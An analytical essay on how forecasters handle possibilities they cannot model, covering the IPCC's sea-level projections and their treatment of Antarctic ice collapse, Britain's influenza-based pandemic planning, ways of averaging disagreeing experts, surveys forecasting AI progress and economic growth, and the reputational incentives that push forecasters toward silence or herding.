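In 2007 scientists could model three causes of rising seas reasonably well: seawater expands as it warms, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica gain snow and lose meltwater at the surface. But ice sheets also flow toward the coast, where the ice often spreads over the water as a floating shelf that holds back the glaciers behind it. If warm water thins the shelf, or the shelf breaks up, those glaciers speed up and carry more ice into the sea.

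West Antarctica is especially vulnerable because much of its ice rests on rock below sea level, in contact with the ocean. Past a certain point, the ice's retreat may sustain itself. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2016) explains this process, which glaciologists call marine ice sheet instability. In a related process, marine ice cliff instability, tall ice cliffs at the sheet's edge crack and collapse under their own weight, which speeds up the retreat. The IPCC's *Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2007) estimated that losing the whole West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by about 5 metres, although even a fast collapse would take centuries.

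The glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica in 1978, yet the first three IPCC reports left rapid ice flow out of their sea-level tables. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a belief that a large Antarctic contribution within a century was unlikely. By 2007 that belief was no longer held so confidently. *Antarctica and the IPCC* (2007), an editorial in Antarctic Science, pointed out that no existing ice-sheet model could reproduce the recent break-up of ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula or the faster flow of the glaciers behind them. The fourth report left rapid ice flow out again, this time because it could not be calculated.

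### The 2007 table

Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation that helped approve the summary, broke down the table's figures on RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. In the highest-emissions scenario, the central estimates were 28 cm from expanding seawater, 12 cm from glaciers, and minus 3 cm from snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. A further 3 cm for faster ice flow brought the total to 40 cm.

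They got those last 3 cm by assuming that the extra ice flow of 1993 to 2003 would continue unchanged for a century. So the table included a number for faster ice flow that did not come from a model. The chapter behind the table, the IPCC's *Projections of Global Average Sea Level Change for the 21st Century* (2007), also gives results for two other assumptions. If the recent speed-up faded, the total would fall by 2 cm. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm, to about 76 cm in the highest scenario. The authors wrote that they could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was, but only the constant rate went into the published range.

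In a caveat after the table, the summary gives the possible extra 10 to 20 cm, adds that "larger values cannot be excluded", and explains that scientists understood ice flow too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

In October 2006 an earlier version, *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006), gave a best estimate of sea-level rise for every scenario, with 43 cm for the highest. It said that growing ice flow might add 10 to 25 percent of the central estimate (4 to 11 cm for the highest scenario), and did not mention that the true figure could be larger. The version that governments approved line by line in Paris had no best estimates for sea level, stated the exclusion in the column heading and warned of larger values. Its warning was stronger than the draft's, although people often suspect government approval of watering down scientific findings.

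The German delegates proposed taking the constant-flow figure out of the table, so that readers could see exactly what it covered. Rahmstorf recalls that nobody supported them, partly because the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The Germans also failed to get the summary to mention that the models underestimated past sea-level rise. From 1961 to 2003 the models gave an average rise of 1.2 mm a year, while the sea rose by 1.8 mm a year. The full chapter, but not the summary, discusses such a gap and concedes that it may mean the projections are too low.

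Many journalists reported the table as good news, because the top of the range had apparently fallen from 88 cm in the 2001 report to 59 cm. But the 88 cm included an allowance of 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice. Without that allowance, and with the same end date and confidence level as in 2007, the older figure comes to about 62 cm. The expected rise had hardly changed, and the range looked narrower largely because the 2007 report excluded one of its biggest uncertainties from it.

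Kopp and colleagues explain why the numbers were repeated more widely than the caveat. Tables and figures stand out from the text and get more attention when people draft, review, approve and present a report. National and regional bodies then borrow the numbers for their own assessments, and local planners reduce them to one or a few sea levels for building codes and land-use plans. A planner can easily copy "59 cm" into a building code but has no obvious place to put "larger values cannot be excluded". When the summary came out in February, journalists also could not look up the calculation that added as much as 17 cm to the highest scenario, because the full report was not published until months later.

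### Why the authors gave no estimate

The IPCC's 2001 report gave a rough long-term figure for a rapid loss of West Antarctic ice, but its 2007 report did not. For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and analysed IPCC documents to find out why.

They conclude that new data were the main cause. The observations had undermined the earlier view that West Antarctica would be stable this century, and scientists had nothing yet to replace it. But the way the IPCC organised its work made the uncertainty harder to handle. The writing teams and the report's structure were new, and the organisation was attracting more public attention. The 2001 report had covered sea level in a single chapter, but the 2007 report spread the evidence over chapters on observed ice, observed sea level, past climates and projections, so no single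 team had all of it.

None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, although they suggested various ways of reaching one. This is evidence against the idea that somebody silenced the worried scientists, but it is not conclusive, since people may not notice or admit pressure when they look back. Disagreement alone could also explain an omission, because a committee that prints only the numbers its members agree on will leave out a disputed one without anyone applying pressure. The same researchers have separately suggested that scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama".

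Other IPCC teams handled disagreement differently in the same round of reports. The team that assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed the whole spread of plausible results, with probabilities. The working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated how confident it was. O'Reilly and colleagues think the sea-level team could have done something similar by publishing the range of possible numbers and scenarios and emphasising that experts did not agree on them. But they allow that the team may have been right not to force a consensus, and they think it would take many more case studies to learn which approach serves policymakers better.

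Oppenheimer had a stake in the question, since the 2007 report cites one of his papers as the source for a possible threshold for large West Antarctic ice losses. But the proposal also appealed to Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, she quotes the study at length and prefers publishing every plausible scenario, including rough calculations. She also blames overconfidence in the 2001 report and wanted the 2007 authors to explain openly what had changed.

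The 2007 report contained the material for such a range. Its chapter on Antarctica states with confidence that West Antarctica would not lose ice faster than about 10 mm of sea level a year, roughly ten times the rate at the time. If the loss had reached that rate immediately and continued for 90 years, it would have added 90 cm. The chapter also gives the opposing argument that Antarctica's existing fast-moving ice streams hold only about 60 cm of sea level that could drain quickly, and that extra snowfall might outweigh the loss. A line in the table could have put the Antarctic contribution anywhere between a slight fall and a rise of 90 cm, with no agreed likelihood. An engineer designing a sea wall could have used that range, although it is very wide.

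### The separate line in the 2021 report

The major IPCC report of 2021 shows the disputed ice processes separately from its main range. In that report, *Ocean Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022) still bases the main range only on processes that can be projected with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, that range is a rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. The chapter then describes a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which ice shelves break up early, both kinds of instability set in around Antarctica, and Greenland melts faster than expected. Under high emissions, these processes together could add more than a metre by 2100.

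On the IPCC's chart of future sea levels, a dashed line above the main range shows this possibility. The line comes from comparing four methods, each with its own probability distribution. Two rely on established ice-sheet modelling, one uses a model in which ice cliffs collapse, and one uses structured expert judgment, in which specialists give their estimates under a fixed procedure. IPCC (2021) takes the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile across the methods included. This gives the main range of 63 to 101 cm with the two established methods, and 63 to 161 cm with all four. The report in effect publishes the disagreement between methods, which adds 60 cm to the top of the range. A 2023 paper whose co-authors include O'Reilly and Oppenheimer explains the approach.

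| IPCC report | Top of the main range | Treatment of rapid Antarctic ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 88 cm by 2100 | Left out as "very unlikely" |
| 2007 | 59 cm by the 2090s | Left out because no model could represent it, with a caveat in the text |
| 2021 | 101 cm by 2100 | Left out of the main range, with a separate line reaching 161 cm |

The three ranges have different starting points and probabilities, so the table shows how the treatment changed rather than how fast the forecast rose.

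Robert Kopp, one of the chapter's lead authors, told NASA that this was the most effective approach so far. He was judging his own work, but it is plainly an improvement on 2007, because a reader who looks only at the chart will see that something lies above the main range.

The line is still easy to misread. It is not an upper limit, since the most pessimistic method gives a 17 percent chance of exceeding it. Its label calls the outcome unlikely, but the chapter says that the likelihood of these processes raising the sea further before 2100 cannot be robustly quantified. The chapter also stresses that the sea will eventually pass 101 cm under any future warming scenario, over centuries or millennia, so only the timing is uncertain.

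The line also depends on SSP5-8.5, the very high emissions path that scenario designers have since called implausible. Planners now need an equivalent line for the emissions they expect. It should be lower, because the methods disagree less when emissions are lower.

Elsewhere, the 2021 report still followed the old rule of leaving out what its models did not include. Its summary gave no estimate of future greenhouse gas releases from thawing permafrost because the underlying models lacked the process, as the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative noted in *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*.

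### What researchers have learned about the ice since

The assumption of constant ice flow did not hold. Fox-Kemper and colleagues estimate that Antarctica lost an average of 49 billion tonnes of ice a year in the 1990s and 148 billion tonnes a year in the 2010s, mostly from West Antarctic glaciers.

In October 2026, glaciologists at the University of California, Irvine, and NASA published results from a model of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica that lets warm seawater reach more of the underside of the ice. They project that the glacier will add up to 3 cm to sea level by 2100 even without further warming (UC Irvine, 2026). That is twice earlier estimates, though the doubling appears in some of the simulations, not all (NASA, 2026). Models may therefore still understate ordinary melting, but 3 cm is small compared with the 60 cm between the main range and the dashed line.

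SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica's Collapsing Ice Cliffs* (2026) reports satellite images of ice cliffs stabilising after an unexpectedly rapid collapse. If cliffs generally behave this way, runaway collapse becomes less credible. Including that mechanism raises the IPCC's upper figure for sea-level rise by 2300 under very high emissions from 6.8 metres to 16.

Defenders of the model-based range can also point to its record. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found that the projections in the 2013 IPCC report have matched observations closely so far. But planners can infer little from this about the end of the century. In *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017) found that different processes drive the present Antarctic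 retreat and late-century changes, and that the two show little correlation in their simulations. On balance, the new evidence makes the most extreme outcomes look less likely, but it doesn't justify going back to publishing the main range alone.

### Britain's influenza plan

A planning scenario can narrow a forecast much as a model can. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt only with influenza. Hallett (2024) concludes in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, lists overreliance on the influenza scenario first among the five major flaws that the inquiry found in British risk assessment.

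Worrying about influenza was sensible, but the choice of scenario also determined what officials built. People with influenza usually become infectious within a day or two, so tracing their contacts does relatively little to stop the disease. A government that plans only for influenza therefore has little reason to set up a large tracing system. When Covid-19 arrived, the government almost entirely abandoned the 2011 strategy, and Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand to the size required.

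Hallett wrote this knowing which pandemic had come, and hindsight makes "wrong pandemic" an easy verdict. It is fairer to ask whether the strategy could have coped with any pandemic that differed much from the scenario. Hallett's finding that it lacked adaptability and paid too little attention to prevention does not depend on knowing that the next virus would be a coronavirus. Officials could also have learned from SARS and MERS, coronavirus diseases that had already killed people in other countries, and the inquiry found that Britain had not learned enough from past outbreaks and exercises.

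The IPCC's readers could find a warning that its range was incomplete, but Hallett found that British ministers did not receive a broad enough range of scientific opinion and that their advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views. A caveat in the strategy that other diseases were possible would not have helped much, because it would not have given Britain a tracing system. In its response to the inquiry, the UK government says it has strengthened its national risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge.

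### Omit, caveat, separate line or expert estimate

An author who cannot model a possibility can leave it out, mention it in a caveat, give it a separate line or ask experts to estimate it.

Leaving out a possibility is easiest to defend when the forecast covers a short period. Under very high emissions, the IPCC's main range for sea level rise by 2050 is 20 to 29 cm, and including the disputed ice processes raises the top of the range to only 40 cm. For 2100, including them raises the top from 101 to 161 cm. The omission therefore matters to somebody building a nuclear power station on the coast, but not to somebody resurfacing a coastal road. Omission also makes sense when nobody has a positive reason to expect the event. Even so, the author should name what is missing, because readers will otherwise treat it as zero.

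A caveat takes very little effort and does not require anyone to invent a number. It suits cases where experts disagree even about the direction of an effect, as they partly did in 2007, when models showed extra snowfall making the Antarctic ice sheet grow. But readers drop caveats. The IPCC put one in the column heading directly above the numbers, and journalists still reported 59 cm as the new upper limit.

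If the chart shows the possibility as a separate line, people who copy the chart are more likely to copy the warning too. Such a line would have been possible in 2007. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from a Norwegian environmental centre, shows the 2007 model range as a dark bar with a lighter extension for the ice sheets. Readers may take the line for a prediction, as many did with RCP8.5, or dismiss it because its label calls it unlikely. Authors can reduce both risks by stating which emissions the line assumes, what would have to happen to the ice, and which early signs to watch for, such as the break-up of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier.

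A structured expert estimate can give readers what the other three usually lack, a probability to compare with their threshold for acting. In the expert exercise that the 2021 report used, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise by 2100 was as high as 2.3 metres, which means a 5 percent chance of a larger rise if emissions are very high. The objection is that the experts do not understand the ice much better than the models represent it, and that nobody can check their judgements by rerunning them, as they could with a model. The result may also depend on which experts the organisers ask and how they combine the answers. These are good reasons to keep expert estimates out of the main range, as the 2021 report did, but weaker reasons not to publish them at all, because a rough probability is often enough for a reader to decide whether to prepare.

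## Combining expert judgments that disagree

When no model can represent a possibility, an institution can ask experts how likely it is. The experts will usually disagree, and the institution has to combine their answers into the single figure most readers expect. If most experts think an event very unlikely and a minority think it likely, the method used to combine their answers can determine whether the event appears in the forecast.

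### Three ways to average 100 experts

Suppose that 75 experts give an event a probability of 1 percent and 25 give it 60 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The 50th and 51st answers are both 1 percent, so the median is 1 percent. It would still be 1 percent if the 25 had answered 99 percent, or if another 24 experts had agreed with them.

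The arithmetic mean adds up the answers and divides by the number of experts:

(75 × 1% + 25 × 60%) / 100 = 15.75%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 1 percent becomes 1/99, or about 0.0101, and 60 percent becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying all 100 odds together and taking the hundredth root gives

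0.0101^0.75 × 1.5^0.25 ≈ 0.0319 × 1.107 ≈ 0.0353.

Dividing these odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability: 0.0353/1.0353, or about 3.4 percent.

A reader who benefits from preparing at any probability above 2 percent would do nothing if they relied on the median, but would prepare if they relied on either of the other figures. A reader whose threshold is 10 percent would prepare only if they relied on the arithmetic mean.

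The median makes sense if everyone is estimating the same thing with random errors and answers far from the middle probably come from typing mistakes or misread questions. It works badly when the answers fall into two clusters, because it then gives the larger cluster's view and drops the smaller one's.

The arithmetic mean suits experts who hold rival theories when nobody can tell which is right, as is roughly the case for glaciologists who disagree about whether ice cliffs collapse. Using the mean amounts to picking an expert at random and believing their answer. But the mean can never be more extreme than the individual answers. If two experts with independent evidence each arrive at 90 percent, somebody who had seen all the evidence would usually be more than 90 percent sure, even though the mean would still be 90. Careless high answers can also distort the mean. If one person in 100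 ticks "certain" by mistake, the mean rises by about a percentage point, which roughly doubles a true figure of 1 percent.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who each have a noisy reading of the same evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. If all the experts learn of a sign that is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, they should all triple their odds, and the geometric mean triples too. But the method is very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which experts judge badly. If the 75 experts had answered 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the geometric mean would have dropped from 3.4 percent to 0.1 percent, while the arithmetic mean would have dropped only from 15.75 percent to 15 percent. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

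A forecast could state that three quarters of the 100 experts answered 1 percent and a quarter answered 60 percent. Readers would learn more from that than from any of the averages, including 3.4 percent and 15.75 percent, which none of the experts believes.

### If the minority is wrong

The 25 experts may be mistaken. If they all relied on the same alarming paper, their judgments are closer to one opinion than to 25. They may also have chosen their field because the danger already worried them. The majority can have similar faults, for instance if most of the 75 are repeating their profession's usual view without having studied the question.

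How much a reader must trust the minority before preparing depends on the cost of the precaution. Let w be the probability that the minority is right. The event's probability, in percent, is then 60w + 1(1 − w), or 1 + 59w. Suppose a cheap precaution is worth taking if that probability is above 2 percent, and an expensive one if it is above 10 percent. The cheap precaution is then justified when w is above 1/59, or about 1.7 percent, and the expensive one when w is above 9/59, or about 15 percent. A reader would therefore have to be more than 98 percent sure that the minority is wrong to skip the cheap precaution, but only about 85 percent sure to skip the expensive one.

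Track records help less than one might hope in combining forecasts that disagree. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been very accurate in earlier competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the 38 outcomes known so far. On four tests of AI ability, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

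On climate technology, however, the specialists were too optimistic. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The people who expected faster change were therefore more accurate in one field and less accurate in another. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on threats to humanity.

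The tournament supports using medians for ordinary questions, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. People can score well on such questions by leaving out rare events, so the scores are weak evidence about how best to combine forecasts of those events.

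### The Chicago Fed survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups about AI and the US economy for a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The groups were economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the general public.

The researchers looked for economists who had published on AI or growth, spoken at conferences or worked in the top 100 economics departments. They sought AI staff at companies behind leading models and at well-funded start-ups, and policy researchers mainly at US think tanks. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 121 (about 2.5 percent) were in the final sample. The survey took eight hours on average, which may explain some of the refusals even though experts were paid $100 an hour. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited.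 Reweighting them by experience and continent changed the main results little, but it cannot correct the sample if economists with unusual views on AI were more willing to spend a day on the survey.

Respondents forecast growth in general and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, while robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and businesses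 might take much longer to adopt it.

| Group | Final sample | Average probability of rapid progress | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Same, if progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 52 | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
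| General public | 401 | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is slightly above the 2.4 percent growth of the previous five years. Eight of the nine official and private baselines that the researchers compared it with are lower, at 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s the economists again expected 2.5 percent, while the two available baselines are 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

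The groups resemble one another, but people within each group differ widely. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their median was 10 percent and their mean was 14 percent, so the choice of average affects the result.

The forecasters differ even more about what rapid progress would do. The median AI professional expects it to bring growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, but a quarter of AI professionals expect 3.1 percent or less and a quarter expect 10 percent or more. About 62 percent of American adults have a job or are looking for one. The median superforecaster expects that share to be 54.6 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid, while a quarter expect 35.9 percent or less.

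### How a normal forecast can include a chance of upheaval

It may seem odd that economists expect ordinary growth while giving a one-in-seven chance to machines outperforming people at most tasks. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Weighting the economists' median growth forecast in each scenario by the scenario's average probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%.

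This is only a rough check, because medians do not strictly combine this way. Without the rapid scenario, the same sum gives about 2.3 percent, so the chance of rapid progress adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the central forecast.

Even a far more dramatic scenario would hardly move a median forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14 percent chance of an economic explosion in which growth is certain to be higher than in any ordinary future. Her overall median is the 58th percentile of growth in the ordinary futures, whether the explosion means growth of 8 percent or 80 percent.

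The other reason is that most economists do not expect rapid AI progress to transform growth. They pointed out that factories and offices took decades to make full use of electricity and computers, and they cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and possible social unrest. Growth of 3.5 percent would be high but not unprecedented, since the US economy averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. No group's median was close to the 30 percent a year that some researchers have discussed.

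Karger and colleagues also mixed the economists' individual probability distributions, which applies the arithmetic-mean method to whole distributions. The upheaval appears in the tails of this mixture. If AI progress is rapid, the mixture gives about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. Multiplying that by the chance of rapid progress, also 14 percent, gives about a 2 percent chance of both. At today's population, participation that low would mean more than 40 million fewer people working or looking for work. A finance ministry with a threshold of 1 percent ought to plan for this, but nobody could guess it from a growth forecast of 2.5 percent.

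The researchers use medians for their main results and the mixture only to show how much people disagree. They cite research suggesting that medians may be more accurate, and other research showing that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time.) These are good reasons to use the median as a best guess, but the mixture is more useful to someone who wants to know which dangers at least some experts take seriously.

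The survey could also lose an extreme view before anyone combined the answers. It asked for each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who saw an 8 percent chance of 30 percent growth could truthfully have answered 1, 2.5 and 4 percent, because the 30 percent outcome would lie above the 90th percentile. The researchers then fitted a bell curve to each person's growth figures, which gives almost no probability to growth that high. They also capped growth at 10 percent in the mixture. They acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have drawn forecasts toward the past.

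They also broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario will happen. Some of the 16 percent may really be disagreement about AI, since two people who both imagine rapid progress can have quite different machines in mind.

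### The expert panel's 23 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

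The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Readers objected in the comments that this was not the same as asking for a probability. One reader pointed out that a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

The difference can be large. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. She expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10 percent to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The average share she should expect is

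0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%,

but the most likely share is 10 percent. She could reasonably answer either, and neither is her probability of rapid progress. If she misread the question, she might have answered 20.

The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself. They said people may still be arguing in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. They also trust the panel's collective verdict more than any one member's. They argued that the objection made little difference to the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one.

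This is a good defence of asking the question, but the 23 percent still can't be read as a probability. The institute's researchers had described the answers as probabilities, so some respondents probably made the same mistake, and nobody can separate them from those who answered the question as written. The Chicago Fed survey is easier to interpret because it asked for probabilities, although they too concerned the scenario that a panel of experts would judge the best match. When LEAP members answered a shortened version of that survey in February 2026, the median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, twice the figure in the original sample.

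Averages may also hide more disagreement in the panel's forecasts than in the growth forecasts. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts to differences between experts. For example, the median expert thought it 60 percent likely that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous, very hard mathematics problems. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81 percent or more, and the most sceptical quarter at 30 percent or less.

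A later round avoids the wording problem by asking how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80 percent and, assuming it happens, expected it by 2050. On average, the experts gave an 11 percent chance that AI would have an impact by 2040 comparable to the rise of humans. The dates depend heavily on who is asked and how. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey they cite has a median of 2047 for a similar milestone, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted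 a year before.

### The scenarios against events by late 2026

Critics of LEAP's scenarios also objected that even the slow one assumed far too much progress, and one critic put its probability below one in a thousand. Actual progress has contradicted that objection, at least in software and mathematics. As of late 2026, the leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is about what the slow scenario describes for 2030.

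The experts were also too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that in July several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents were finding formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions.

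This evidence favours the experts who expected faster progress, and it justifies giving the rapid scenario more weight than it had in the 2025 averages. But that scenario also requires machines to surpass people at most physical tasks, and a mathematical proof is no evidence of that. The evidence also does not test the economists' growth forecasts, which run to 2029 and depend on how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

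### What groups fail to discuss

Discussion lets a minority explain its reasons, which averaging does not, but it does not always produce agreement. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, points out that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated the risks of AI for months and had incentives to persuade one another, yet their estimates did not converge. The organisers could publish both groups' figures. A committee that must agree on a single answer can leave out a possibility because the one member who knows why it is plausible never mentions the reason, or mentions it once and nobody discusses it further.

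The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985. They had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student had read everything, 83 percent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student read about all four bad qualities but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each student. These groups could still have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but fewer than a quarter of them did.

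Stasser and Titus explained part of this result by simple chance. Suppose that each member mentions any given fact they know with a probability of 30 percent. A fact that all four members know then comes up with a probability of

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%,

while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 percent of the time. In a committee of ten, the figures are 97 and 30 percent, so inviting more people makes the imbalance worse unless the newcomers know the neglected fact too. People also arrive with a preference based on what they have read, and tend to bring up facts that support it.

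In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned shared information more than unshared information, and the difference was about two standard deviations, a very large effect. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting face to face worked no better than communicating by computer.

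The researchers deliberately made the task hard by arranging the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer. In a real committee, the facts that only one person knows will often point the same way as the shared ones, and losing them then does little harm. Forecasters also have weeks and written files, while the students had a short meeting. The eightfold difference is therefore a poor guide to how often official forecasts go wrong in this way.

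A group is most likely to miss a fact that only one member knows when specialists each hold a different part of the evidence, as the IPCC's chapter teams did in 2007 when they assessed sea-level rise. An organiser can reduce this risk with little effort by having all members write down their probabilities and reasons before the first meeting and circulating them. The member with the unusual fact then does not have to find the right moment to raise it, and if the group still disagrees afterwards, the written reasons can be the basis for a recorded dissent.

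## How concern for credibility shapes what authors write

A committee member who has unusual evidence can share it with colleagues and still not want it in the published text. If the text warns of an event that never happens, whoever signed it looks foolish or partisan, and readers may take the next warning less seriously. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harm that forecasts can do, one forecaster spoke of a "reputational cost of being wrong". Another complained that people blame the forecast for lost sales and forget that every forecast has some error.

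### The author's threshold

Suppose an author is deciding whether to issue a warning that nobody else is making. If the event happens, the author gains g in reputation. If it does not, the author loses b. Silence costs nothing. When the event has probability p, the expected gain from writing is

p × g − (1 − p) × b,

which is positive only if

p > b/(g + b).

If a false alarm harms an author's credibility twice as much as a correct warning helps it, warning of an event improves the author's credibility on average only when the event's probability is above 2/3, or about 67 percent. For a reader who would benefit from preparing at a probability of 2 percent, an author protecting their credibility will therefore leave out useful warnings about events with probabilities between 2 and 67 percent.

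Silence is not always free, of course. If people punish the author for missing an event, silence has an expected cost of p × k, where k is the penalty. Writing is then better when

p > b/(g + k + b).

If b and k are both 2g, the author's threshold drops to 40 percent, which is still 20 times the reader's. Increasing the penalty for missed events closes this gap slowly. With b at 2g, k would have to be 97g to bring the author's threshold down to the reader's 2 percent. Making false alarms less embarrassing closes the gap faster. With k at 2g, the author's threshold reaches 2 percent once b falls to about 6 percent of g.

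Nobody has measured these quantities for official forecasts, and they vary with the job. A newspaper columnist can keep a reputation for years after one spectacular correct call, while readers forget the wrong ones. If the credit for a correct call (g) is 49 times the blame for a wrong one (b), the columnist benefits on average from any call with more than a 2 percent chance of being right, even if staying silent carries no penalty. Official forecasts usually don't name the people who drafted them, so those people get little of the credit for a bold call that proves right, but their superiors know whom to blame for one that proves wrong.

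### Why forecasters copy one another

The penalty for missing an event is also smaller if everybody else missed it. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) traces the economics of herding back to this remark. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein formalized the idea, showing that under certain conditions people who care about their reputations will imitate others and ignore their own information.

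A small example shows how their argument works. Two analysts each forecast whether an event will happen, and the event has a 50 percent chance of happening. Each analyst has a 50 percent chance of being able. Able analysts all see the same evidence, which points the right way 70 percent of the time. The others guess. An employer who knows all this and assumes that both analysts report honestly would judge one of them as follows.

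| Result | Employer's probability that the analyst is able |
|---|---|
| Both analysts right | 64% |
| Both analysts wrong | 53% |
| This analyst right, the other wrong | 47% |
| This analyst wrong, the other right | 20% |

Keynes thought that failing with others was better for a person's reputation than succeeding alone, and the same is true for an analyst if able analysts all see the same evidence. When two analysts disagree, at least one of them must then be guessing, so an analyst who already knows a colleague's forecast does best to copy it, whatever his or her own evidence shows.

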